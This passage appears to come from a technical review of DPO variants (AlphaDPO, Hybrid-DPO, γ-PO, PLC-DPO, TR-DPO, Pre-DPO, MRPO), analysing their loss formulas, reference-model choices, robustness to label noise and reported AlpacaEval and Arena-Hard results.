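$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; U(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

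$U$ is the uniform distribution they associate with SimPO, and κ sets how strongly the ratio of policy to SFT model counts. (They call this exponent α, but κ avoids a clash with the blend weight.) Nobody has to train or store the implicit reference, because the loss needs only its margin on each pair. Taking logarithms gives the offset

$$\gamma + \kappa M, \qquad M = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) = \beta D.$$

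A uniform distribution can't supply the constant γ, as the previous section explained, so in practice γ is SimPO's hand-tuned margin. The new term, $M$, is β times the margin the policy has gained over the SFT model. At the first step the policy and the SFT model are identical, so $M$ is zero for every pair and the offset is γ, as in SimPO. Later, the pairs whose margin has grown most get the highest targets.

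On average $D$ grows during training, so the raw offset would keep rising for most pairs. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues convert $M$ to a z-score, subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$M^* = \frac{M - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}.$$

A pair with an average gain now has a target of γ, and a pair two standard deviations above average has a target of γ + 2κ. (At the very first step $\sigma_M$ is zero, so the code needs some convention for getting started.)

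There is another problem. $M^*$ depends on the policy, so training could reduce the loss by lowering a pair's target instead of improving its margin. Wu and colleagues block this with a stop-gradient, written sg, which makes the optimiser treat the offset as a constant at each step. With SimPO's length-normalised margin, the final loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m_\theta - \text{sg}[\gamma + \kappa M^*]\big).$$

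### The sign of the reference margin

Wu and colleagues describe AlphaDPO as running from SimPO at κ = 0 to DPO at κ = 1. They are right about SimPO, but the algebra doesn't lead to DPO. Leave out both kinds of normalisation and collect the terms inside σ:

$$\beta\Delta_\theta - \gamma - \kappa\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) = (1-\kappa)\beta\Delta_\theta + \kappa\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \gamma.$$

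AlphaDPO adds the reference margin, whereas DPO subtracts it. At κ = 1, the policy margin disappears from the expression. Training still widens the policy margin because of the stop-gradient, but each pair's gradient weight stays fixed at $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta_{\text{ref}})$.

The two pairs from the first section, with β = 0.1 and reference margins of +20 and −20, had DPO weights of 0.88 and 0.12 once the policy gave both responses in a pair equal probability. With γ = 0 and κ = 1, AlphaDPO gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88 throughout training, so the pair with the −20 margin now has the larger weight.

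Wu and colleagues use κ values of only 0.05 and 0.2. At κ = 0.2, the same two pairs would have weights of 0.40 and 0.60 when the policy margin is zero. This mildly corrects premature satisfaction, the fading of DPO's gradient on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. But it also means that the SFT model doesn't act as an anchor, because among pairs with the same policy margin, AlphaDPO gives the most weight to those where the policy has gained most over the SFT model.

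### AlphaDPO's results

Wu and colleagues trained four chat models on data in the style of Meng and colleagues' instruct setup. In the table, v0.2 means that the stronger reward model ArmoRM ranked the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | AlphaDPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, Arena-Hard | AlphaDPO, Arena-Hard |
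|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, v0.2 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 57.8 | 60.8 |

AlphaDPO beats SimPO in all eight comparisons. Wu and colleagues put the average gain over the best baseline on AlpacaEval 2 at 3 points, but their table gives 2.25. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points for similar models on the same benchmark. No single gain is conclusive, though chance alone would be unlikely to favour AlphaDPO every time. AlphaDPO also scored 1.5 to 2.0 points above SimPO on all four models when Wu and colleagues removed length normalisation from both methods.

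However, SimPO and AlphaDPO weren't tuned equally. The listed search for SimPO covers β from 2 to 8, while AlphaDPO's best setting for two of the four models has β = 10. Meng and colleagues had also chosen β = 10 for SimPO on the v0.2 data. A sweep of κ is better evidence for the new term, since scores on every model rose as κ increased from zero.

### What the extra term does

Wu and colleagues also tried other implicit references, which lets us separate the policy's contribution from the SFT model's. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

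| Version | Llama-3, v0.2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ alone (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| $U(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\kappa$ (AlphaDPO) | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| $U\pi_\theta^\kappa$ | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| $U\pi_{\text{ref}}^\kappa$ | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| $U(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\kappa$ | 56.3 | over 32 |
| AlphaDPO without z-scores | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| AlphaDPO with γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| AlphaDPO without the stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 |

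Multiplying by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference margin the same sign as in DPO, and dividing by it gives the opposite sign. On Llama-3, both versions score 0.7 points above SimPO, a difference well within the noise. On Mistral, dividing raises the score above SimPO's and multiplying lowers it below. If the SFT model helped by supplying the same correction as in DPO, multiplying should have scored higher than dividing, but it did not for either model.

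The version with the policy alone gets about half of the improvement on Llama-3 and two thirds of it on Mistral, without any SFT model. Ignoring the z-scores, its gradient weight is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - (1-\kappa)\beta m_\theta\big),$$

which falls more slowly than SimPO's as the margin grows. A smaller β inside the weight would do the same. So a good part of AlphaDPO's advantage may come from training longer on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and a more thorough search of SimPO's settings might recover some of it.

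It's hard to say how strong the per-pair adjustment is, because the listed hyperparameters can be read in two ways. For the v0.2 data they are β = 10, γ = 0.4 and κ = 0.2. Taken literally, a gain two standard deviations above average raises the offset by 0.4, which changes the gradient weight by at most 0.1. On Mistral and Gemma, where κ is 0.05, the same gain changes the weight by at most 0.025. But the listed γ values for Mistral and the two Llama-3 setups (0.15, 0.6 and 0.4) are much closer to the γ/β ratios in Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs (0.12, 0.56 and 0.30) than to the γ values in those runs (0.3, 1.4 and 3). If the listed values are ratios, and the code multiplies the whole offset by β, the same gain on the v0.2 data raises the offset by 4, and the adjustment can dominate a pair's weight.

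The collapse without the stop-gradient is easier to explain. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $D$ across pairs. With the loss as printed, the gradient pushes up the log-probability of a preferred response of length $|y_w|$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} - \frac{\kappa}{s}.$$

Early in training, $s$ is small, so the negative term dominates and training lowers the probability of preferred responses. For a 400-token response at the v0.2 settings, this lasts until $s$ exceeds 8. The resulting Llama-3 model scored 2.7, below the untrained model's 24.0. Mistral's settings give the same threshold of 8, yet Mistral improved on its starting score of 19.0. If the listed γ values are ratios, the thresholds become 80 for Llama-3 and 20 for Mistral, which would better explain why only Mistral improved.

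### Hybrid-DPO's clipped reference

Yuan and colleagues make a smaller change to DPO. Their offset is

$$\beta \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the reference model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. If it gives the preferred response a lower probability, the pair is pessimistic, and the loss replaces the negative reference margin with zero, leaving only the policy margin. In Yuan and colleagues' example of premature satisfaction, where β = 1, this raises the gradient weight from 0.119 to 0.731.

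Clipping has less effect in practice than in the example, because β is usually much smaller than 1. At β = 0.01, the value in the controlled comparison, the same pair has a weight of 0.4950 under DPO and 0.5025 under Hybrid-DPO. Clipping makes a substantial difference only when the reference margin is tens of nats below zero (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm).

Margins that large often come from length. Suppose every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, so the reference margin is −50. With β = 0.01, the pair starts with a weight of 0.50 in DPO and 0.62 in Hybrid-DPO. If the preferred response is instead 100 tokens shorter, the reference margin is +50, clipping has no effect and the weight is 0.50 in both. Hybrid-DPO therefore gives extra weight to pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, much as the blend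 without length normalisation did. Yuan and colleagues avoid length normalisation because they find it sensitive to its settings.

Clipping also changes how the loss treats disagreement between judges. Suppose judges split evenly over two responses and the reference favours one of them by a margin $a$. When a judge prefers that response, the offset is $\beta a$, and when a judge prefers the other, it is zero. The best scaled margin $z$ then satisfies

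$$\sigma(\beta a - z) = \sigma(z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{\beta a}{2}.$$

DPO's best value is $\beta a$. On evenly contested pairs, clipping halves the influence of the reference, just as a fixed blend with α = 0.5 does.

### How much of the gain comes from clipping

To isolate the effect of clipping, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO from the same SFT model, using the same reference and hyperparameters. Hybrid-DPO raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4% and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 28.8. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of the time. DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses reached only 26.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so raising the probability of preferred responses doesn't alone explain the improvement.

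The main version of Hybrid-DPO also uses a model already trained with SimPO as its reference, and its loss subtracts a constant margin of 10, which Yuan and colleagues call a "home advantage". The table shows how much each part contributes. Its last column averages the length-controlled and raw win rates of a base and an instruct version of Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Base model, length-controlled | Average of four scores |
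|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 36.5 |
| Clipping only | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| Clipping and added margin | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Clipping and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2 | 39.6 |
| Full Hybrid-DPO | 34.7 | 41.0 |

Clipping alone accounts for a little over half of the improvement over DPO. With an SFT reference, Hybrid-DPO roughly matches SimPO, even with the added margin. Its length-controlled scores are 29.3 on the base model and 45.3 on the instruct model, slightly below SimPO's 30.7 and 46.0, while its raw scores are slightly higher. Hybrid-DPO clearly beats SimPO only when its reference was trained with SimPO, which adds a second round of preference training that the SimPO baseline didn't get. A fairer test would give plain DPO the same SimPO-trained reference, to show whether clipping still matters when the reference is good.

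Full Hybrid-DPO also beat both DPO and SimPO on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, on Qwen-2.5-7B and on a different preference dataset, HelpSteer2. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, its lead over SimPO shrank from 47.9 against 40.0 in raw win rate to 38.9 against 38.4 in length-controlled win rate. This suggests that its answers were longer, as the calculation above would predict.

Yuan and colleagues say that the method causes no additional damage to other abilities. Its average over six standard tests was the highest in three of four setups, but its results in mathematics were less favourable. On GSM8K, the instruct version of Llama-3 fell from 74.8% to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with Hybrid-DPO.

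### Conflicting results on the added margin

The added margin raised Hybrid-DPO's average by about 1.5 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues found in *RainbowPO* that adding a margin to DPO lowered its scores. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues used an SFT reference, and with that kind of reference Yuan and colleagues gained only 0.1 points on average from the margin. On the base model, the margin raised the length-controlled score by 0.5 and lowered the raw score by 1.4.

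The disagreement is therefore limited to the runs with a SimPO-trained reference, where adding the margin raised each of the four scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The size of the margin is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The loss multiplies the margin by β, so at β = 0.01 a margin of 10 becomes an offset of 0.1, which is within the range that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Tuning may explain more, because Yuan and colleagues searched only two values of β for Hybrid-DPO, 0.01 and 0.1. An added margin acts much like a smaller β, so it could have made up for a β that was too large, whereas Zhao and colleagues had already tuned their β. A margin may also actually work better with a stronger reference, but nobody has tested this directly. Chance is another plausible explanation, since the four scores come from only two pairs of trained models and each gain is about as large as the benchmark's standard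 error.

### When the label is wrong

A reference model that disagrees with a label is sometimes right, and clipping its margin to zero removes the only signal in the loss that could limit the damage from a wrong label. Suppose a judge picked the worse response by mistake, the reference margin is −20 and β = 0.1. By the time the policy is indifferent between the two responses, DPO's weight on this pair has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, and Hybrid-DPO's from 0.88 to 0.50.

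How serious this is depends on how good the reference is. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the reference correctly ranks 55% of response pairs. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a pessimistic pair has a wrong label is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.55}{0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.45} = 0.23,$$

barely more than the 20% for pairs in general. For a reference that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, the chance would be 69%. SFT models rank recorded pairs about as well as a coin flip, so with an SFT reference, clipping throws away very little information about which labels are wrong. The objection becomes stronger as the reference improves, and Hybrid-DPO needs a better reference to beat SimPO.

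Ordinary DPO isn't safe from label noise either. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly swapped the labels on 10% and 30% of pairs. The policy moved away from the reference more slowly, and its performance dropped significantly. The loss itself predicts the slower movement. If similar pairs carry wrong labels at a rate ε, the best gained margin is at most

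$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With β = 0.1 this is 22 at 10% noise and 8.5 at 30%.

### Margins based on confidence

Sun and colleagues designed γ-PO to handle unreliable labels. It gives each pair its own target margin $\gamma_i$, which is larger when the policy already separates the two responses clearly. In each batch, the algorithm chooses the margins that minimise the preference loss plus a penalty for making them too unequal. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most for pairs the policy hasn't separated, so those pairs get the smallest targets and less weight in training. If the policy scores both responses equally, cutting the target from 1 to 0.5 reduces the pair's gradient weight from 0.73 to 0.62.

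*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) does the reverse. It gives more weight to pairs with a small margin, on the grounds that they are the most informative, and reports better results than its baselines on a summarisation task. Which approach makes sense depends on why the margin is small. The label may be unreliable, in which case the pair should get less weight, or the distinction may be real but hard to learn, in which case it should get more. The margin alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. The paper tested the method on only one kind of task and left noisier data for later work.

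One way around this is to get the strength of each preference from outside the policy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets DPO's margins from the original UltraFeedback scores, or infers them from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. *AMaPO* (2025) also adapts the margin, but it measures success mainly by ranking accuracy, which can keep rising while answers get worse.

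### Tests with flipped labels

On clean data, γ-PO improved SimPO's length-controlled win rate on all four models tested, by 5.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 1.1 and 1.9 points for the others. Sun and colleagues then flipped some of the labels in Mistral-7B-Instruct's training data. The table compares SimPO alone, with γ-PO, and with label smoothing, which mixes in a small amount of the loss for the opposite label.

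| Labels flipped | SimPO | With γ-PO | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.3 | 31.2 | 28.9 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| 20% | 24.5 | 25.9 | 25.8 |

γ-PO beat SimPO at every noise level, but its lead didn't grow as the noise increased. Between clean data and 20% noise, γ-PO lost 5.3 points, SimPO lost 4.8 and label smoothing lost 3.1. The adaptive margin therefore didn't make the model less sensitive to noise, although Sun and colleagues take the results as evidence of robustness.

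γ-PO did less well in an outside test. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several robust methods with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as the judge. γ-PO was no better than DPO, with an average win rate of 49.7% against it. Cho, Ahn and Yun used one fixed recipe throughout, whereas Sun and colleagues tuned γ-PO's penalty and found that it matters a lot, which may explain part of the difference.

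Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with γ-PO after flipping 30% of the labels, and it won only 31.3% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on clean labels. The test has 80 questions, so the standard error is over five points. It doesn't include a DPO model trained on the noisy labels, so we can't tell whether γ-PO reduced the damage they caused.

Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, does more than change a margin. It computes the z-score of $\beta D$, the same kind of quantity as AlphaDPO's $M^*$, and treats a strongly negative value as evidence that the label is wrong. The loss is a weighted mixture of three terms. One trains on the label as given, one on the reversed label, and one, for pairs that look like ties, discourages a large margin in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because $D$ contains no information at first.

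This makes better use of the reference than checking whether it agrees with the label. By then the policy has learned from thousands of other pairs, and the reference serves only as a baseline for what the policy has learned. With 20% of labels flipped, the score PLC-DPO derives from $D$ was higher for a random flipped pair than for a random unflipped one 73% of the time. Even with 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, and its average over the 57 combinations was 60.5%. Removing the reversed-label part took away most of its advantage.

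The detector is far from precise, though. With only 5% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO put 26.5% of its total weight on reversal, and with 30% flipped it put 47%. Cho and colleagues reply that the original data contains errors of its own and that the weights are training signals rather than counts of wrong labels. They also acknowledge that the policy may confirm its own early mistakes, because it helps decide which labels to trust during training. Warm-up and a fixed reference reduce that risk, but they don't help with errors that the policy and the reference share.

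## Using a stronger, moving or combined reference model

AlphaDPO and Hybrid-DPO change how the loss uses the reference margin. Other researchers keep the DPO loss and change the model that supplies the margin. They agree that the policy needs a reference but see no reason to use the SFT model, since preference training should improve on it.

### Borrowing a stronger model

Liu and colleagues trained mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b with two stronger chat models as references. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is the same size as the models in training and scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is ten times as large and scores 34.40. They tried five values of β between 0.005 and 10 for each pairing. The table gives the best length-controlled win rates, each with its β in brackets.

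| Model in training | Before DPO | SFT reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1.0) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1.0) | 11.17 (1.0) |

The best result, 20.25, is 4 points above what mistral-7b reached with its SFT reference, a gap too large for sampling error to explain easily. It is also just below the stronger reference's own score of 20.55. The two scores may be so close because training in effect raises the policy's margin to the reference's and then stops. With β = 1, a pair's gradient weight is 0.993 when the policy margin is 5 below the reference margin and 0.007 when it is 5 above. A difference of 5 is small, since margins between whole responses often run to tens.

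At that β, DPO is largely distillation, which means training one model to imitate a better one. The policy learns almost entirely from pairs on which the reference has the larger margin, because the other pairs have almost no weight. It would be useful to compare this with fine-tuning mistral-7b directly on the stronger model's answers, which might give much of the same improvement.

On this view, a larger β makes sense with a better reference because the model gains more from staying close to it. Liu and colleagues say that the best β is larger when the reference is both stronger and suitable. But the best β was also 1.0 for tulu-2-7b with the Mistral reference, where training left the model slightly worse than before. A large best β therefore doesn't show that a reference suits the model.

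### Compatibility

Liu and colleagues explain the mixed results by saying that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. They describe mistral-7b and the Mistral reference as fine-tuned versions of the same base model, while tulu-2-7b comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. The two models can use different tokenizers, as tulu-2-7b and Llama 3 do, because the loss uses only the log-probability of each whole response.

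One reason resemblance might matter is that rare words and unusual phrasing lower a response's log-probability, and subtracting the reference margin removes this effect only if it is about the same size in both models. Suppose two unrelated models differ by 30 in their margins on a pair, only because they were trained on different text. With β = 1, a label that 90% of judges agree with adds only 2.2 to the best margin, far less than that difference of 30. A small β would reduce this problem, which is consistent with the result for mistral-7b with the Llama reference, where the best β was 0.01, but not with the result for tulu-2-7b with the Mistral reference, which stopped producing usable text at every β of 0.1 or below.

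The evidence for compatibility is thin. With the Llama reference, tulu-2-7b's gain of 0.7 points and mistral-7b's loss of 0.9 are both within sampling error. That leaves one clear success and one clear failure, both with the Mistral reference. These two results show that a reference's strength doesn't determine whether it helps, but they don't establish that similarity between model families does, because the two starting models also differ in other ways. Tulu-2-7b may be more fragile, since it also collapsed with its own SFT reference at β = 0.005.

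A proper test would need many pairings and a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest KL divergence but note that estimates of it vary widely because the space of possible responses is large.

### Moving the reference during training

A developer can avoid the compatibility problem by taking the reference from the training run itself. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which starts with the SFT model as the reference and updates it as the policy improves. "TR" stands for trust region, an optimisation term for the limited area that each stage of a search must stay within.

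They update the reference in two ways. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every $N$ steps. A soft update averages the two sets of parameters after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \rho\,\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here ρ is the policy's share (Gorbatovski and colleagues call it α). With ρ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO.

After a hard update, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair's gradient weight returns to one half. Pairs that the policy had already learned start to affect training again, and so do mislabelled pairs.

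Soft updates keep the weights near one half throughout training. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by $(1-\rho)/\rho$ steps on average. That is 9 steps for ρ = 0.1 but only a quarter of a step for ρ = 0.8, one of the best settings. The reference is then almost the current policy, so every pair gets nearly the same weight. This uniform weighting brings back the risk of degeneration, and Gorbatovski and colleagues saw instability at ρ = 0.9 and when the policy was copied into the reference more often than every 16 steps.

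### TR-DPO's results

Llama-3-8B in the base setup improved the most. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores for ρ = 0.8 and $N$ = 32.

| Method | Base, length-controlled | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

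Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of training the DPO models themselves. This matters most in the instruct setup, where the training data also differed, with each pair drawn from eight sampled responses instead of five. In that setup, raw win rates rose by about 9 points and length-corrected win rates by about 3, so the TR-DPO models probably also wrote longer answers.

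The improvement in the base setup is more convincing because it grows with the update rate. The score rose from 17.2 at ρ = 0.1, close to the borrowed DPO score, to 27.3 at ρ = 0.8. Hard updates gave 20.3 when the policy was copied every 256 steps and 27.7 when it was copied every 32. This result is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that uniform weights waste data, since the best scores came from the settings that kept the weights most uniform.

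The experiments with Pythia models are less persuasive. Gorbatovski and colleagues used $N$ = 512 on a dataset of Reddit summaries, and their 6.9-billion-parameter model beat DPO in 49.4% of comparisons and lost in 41.0%. The dataset has 73,396 training pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. If each batch counts as a step, the reference changed only once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. Until then the run was ordinary DPO. A change that late is unlikely to have had much effect, and the 12-billion-parameter model trained in the same way lost slightly more often than it won.

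More frequent updates hurt performance on the Anthropic dialogue data. With a copy every 64 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 29.6% of comparisons with DPO and lost 51.0%, but it won more than it lost at every interval from 256 steps upward. The best interval therefore varies widely between setups, and developers have to find it by trial.

TR-DPO adds only 3% to 4% to DPO's training time. But developers can't compute the reference scores once and store them, because the reference model keeps changing.

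### How far a moving reference lets the policy go

In theory, a fixed reference limits the policy's total movement, since the optimal gain in margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ when a share $p$ of judges prefer $y_w$. Now suppose training reaches this optimum, copies the policy into the reference and starts again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β), so after $k$ copies

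$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(k+1)\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Copying the policy into the reference model $k$ times, with each round of training run to completion, gives the best policy for ordinary DPO with β divided by $k+1$. One copy therefore doubles the margin the policy can gain over the SFT model. On UltraFeedback, copying every 32 steps gives about 14 copies, which would allow 15 times the original gain if each round ran to completion. No round does, so in practice the length of training limits how far the policy moves.

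Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the SFT model on the dialogue data, where $N$ = 512 gives two copies. The formula predicts that TR-DPO at β = 0.03 moves as far as DPO at β = 0.01, and the two methods did reach about the same divergence at those values. The close match may be luck, because the formula assumes complete rounds.

The experiments suggest that a moving reference offers something a smaller β doesn't, even if the methods can reach the same policies. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. When the models stayed close to the SFT model, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. Further away, DPO's answers got worse, while TR-DPO's kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. At equal divergence, the TR-DPO models also gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the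 rejected responses, so they had moved less probability to text that no judge had compared.

The path to the final policy therefore seems to matter as well as the distance. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that DPO's loss surface flattens as the gradient weights approach zero, which makes it hard to reverse a policy's loss of probability on both responses, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. A simpler possibility is that a moving reference with a larger β limits how much any pair's margin can grow between reference updates, whereas DPO with a small β lets some margins grow very large early in training.

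The evidence is too limited to establish either explanation, because the comparison of quality at equal distance used only one small Pythia model. The Llama results show that moving the reference needn't damage other abilities. In the base setup, the models' averages on MixEval, a collection of standard tests, were 71.1 and 71.3 with TR-DPO and 71.2 with DPO.

### Training a reference and starting again

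Pre-DPO, which Pan and colleagues proposed, also takes its reference from preference training, but then restarts the policy. The developer first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO, and the result becomes the "guiding reference". The developer then trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs, with the guiding reference as the reference model.

At the first step of the second run, a pair's gradient weight is

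$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{guide}} - \Delta_{\text{SFT}})\big),$$

so it depends on how much the pair's margin changed during the first run. An ordinary second epoch of DPO does the opposite. There the policy starts from the trained model and the reference is still the SFT model, so the two margins change places. With β = 0.05, the weights are:

| Change in margin during the first run | Second epoch of DPO | Pre-DPO |
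|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A second epoch concentrates on pairs that the first epoch failed to learn, while Pre-DPO concentrates on pairs that the first run learned easily. As with γ-PO, Pre-DPO's weighting helps if the difficult pairs are mostly mislabelled or beyond the model's ability. It doesn't protect against a wrong label that the first run has already learned, because that pair now gets a high weight.

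In Pre-DPO, as in TR-DPO, the reference has already moved, so the theoretical limit is further from the SFT model. If the first run reaches its optimum with β₁ and the second with β₂, the total gain in margin is $\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the base setup, Pan and colleagues chose β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.05, so the second run extends the limit by only 10%. The benefit of Pre-DPO in that case must come mainly from the reweighting or from the restart.

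Pan and colleagues tested both kinds of guide on four models. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

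All eight Pre-DPO models beat their own guides, by 2.5 points on average, and seven also beat them on Arena-Hard. A single gain of one to three points is weak evidence on this benchmark, but gains this consistent are hard to attribute to chance.

The choice of guide makes a larger difference than the second run. On the Qwen base model, the two Pre-DPO runs use the same loss and β (0.2) but different guides, and they score 27.4 and 37.2. The policy gets most of its quality from the guide, including the benefit of SimPO's length normalisation, which the loss in the second run doesn't have. This is again close to distillation, and it fits the results of Hybrid-DPO, which clearly beat SimPO only with a SimPO-trained reference.

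Pan and colleagues also report that gradient weights after training are higher on average with Pre-DPO than with DPO, which they read as better use of the data. But the weight depends on the gap between the policy's margin and the reference's, and the guide has larger margins than the SFT model. Using the guide as the reference would therefore raise the weights even if the final policies were identical.

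### The cost of a second run

Pre-DPO doubles the training. The two-epoch DPO runs described earlier, which use the same computation, scored 11.0 in the base setup and 35.2 in the instruct setup, while Pre-DPO with a DPO guide scored 12.5 and 39.3. The gap in the instruct setup is good evidence that the guide helps beyond the extra training. However, Pan and colleagues list separately tuned settings for Pre-DPO but none for the two-epoch runs, so part of the gap may come from tuning. The comparison also omits a natural alternative, continuing to train the guide with itself as the reference, which would show whether restarting from the initial model is necessary.

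They then split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each, using a guide trained on either the same half or the other one. Guides trained on the same half did better, by 1.0 point on one half and 0.3 on the other. Pan and colleagues conclude that a guide works best on pairs it has seen, but these gaps are too small to establish that.

In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, however, a stronger reference brought little or no improvement, even after a search over β. They used their best DPO-trained mistral-7b, which scored 16.24, as the reference for training mistral-7b again from the start. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1.0 but between 14.8 and 15.2 at the other four values.

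### Combining several references

A developer with several good models could also use all of them. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, proposed MRPO for this purpose and reported gains of more than 5% over DPO on some tasks. Their starting point is an objective with a separate KL penalty for each reference $\pi_k$, weighted by shares $w_k$ that sum to 1. These penalties combine into one expression:

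$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}}\right].$$

The denominator is a geometric mixture of the references, apart from a normalising factor that cancels within each pair. The exact loss is therefore ordinary DPO with a single offset subtracted for each pair, $\beta \sum_k w_k \Delta_k$, however many references there are. Here $\Delta_k$ is the margin under reference $k$.

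Le and colleagues instead derived their loss from a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean of the probabilities. For whole responses, this can give a very different margin from the geometric mean. Suppose one reference gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −100 and −110, a margin of +10, and another gives them −120 and −115, a margin of −5. With equal shares, the geometric mixture has a margin of +2.5, halfway between the two. The harmonic mean has a margin of −5.0, matching the second reference, because the lowest probability dominates. A weak language model that assigns low probability to all text could therefore override better ones.

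The other approach, multi-DPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and takes a weighted sum. Its gradient weight is the average of the weights from each reference. The two approaches differ when the references disagree. Suppose β = 0.1, the policy margin is +20, and two equally weighted references have margins of +40 and −40. The geometric mixture has an average margin of zero, so the pair's gradient weight is σ(−2) = 0.12 and the pair has little effect on training. With multi-DPO, the weight is the average of 0.88 and 0.002, which is 0.44, so the pair still has a sizeable effect.

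### One reference or seven

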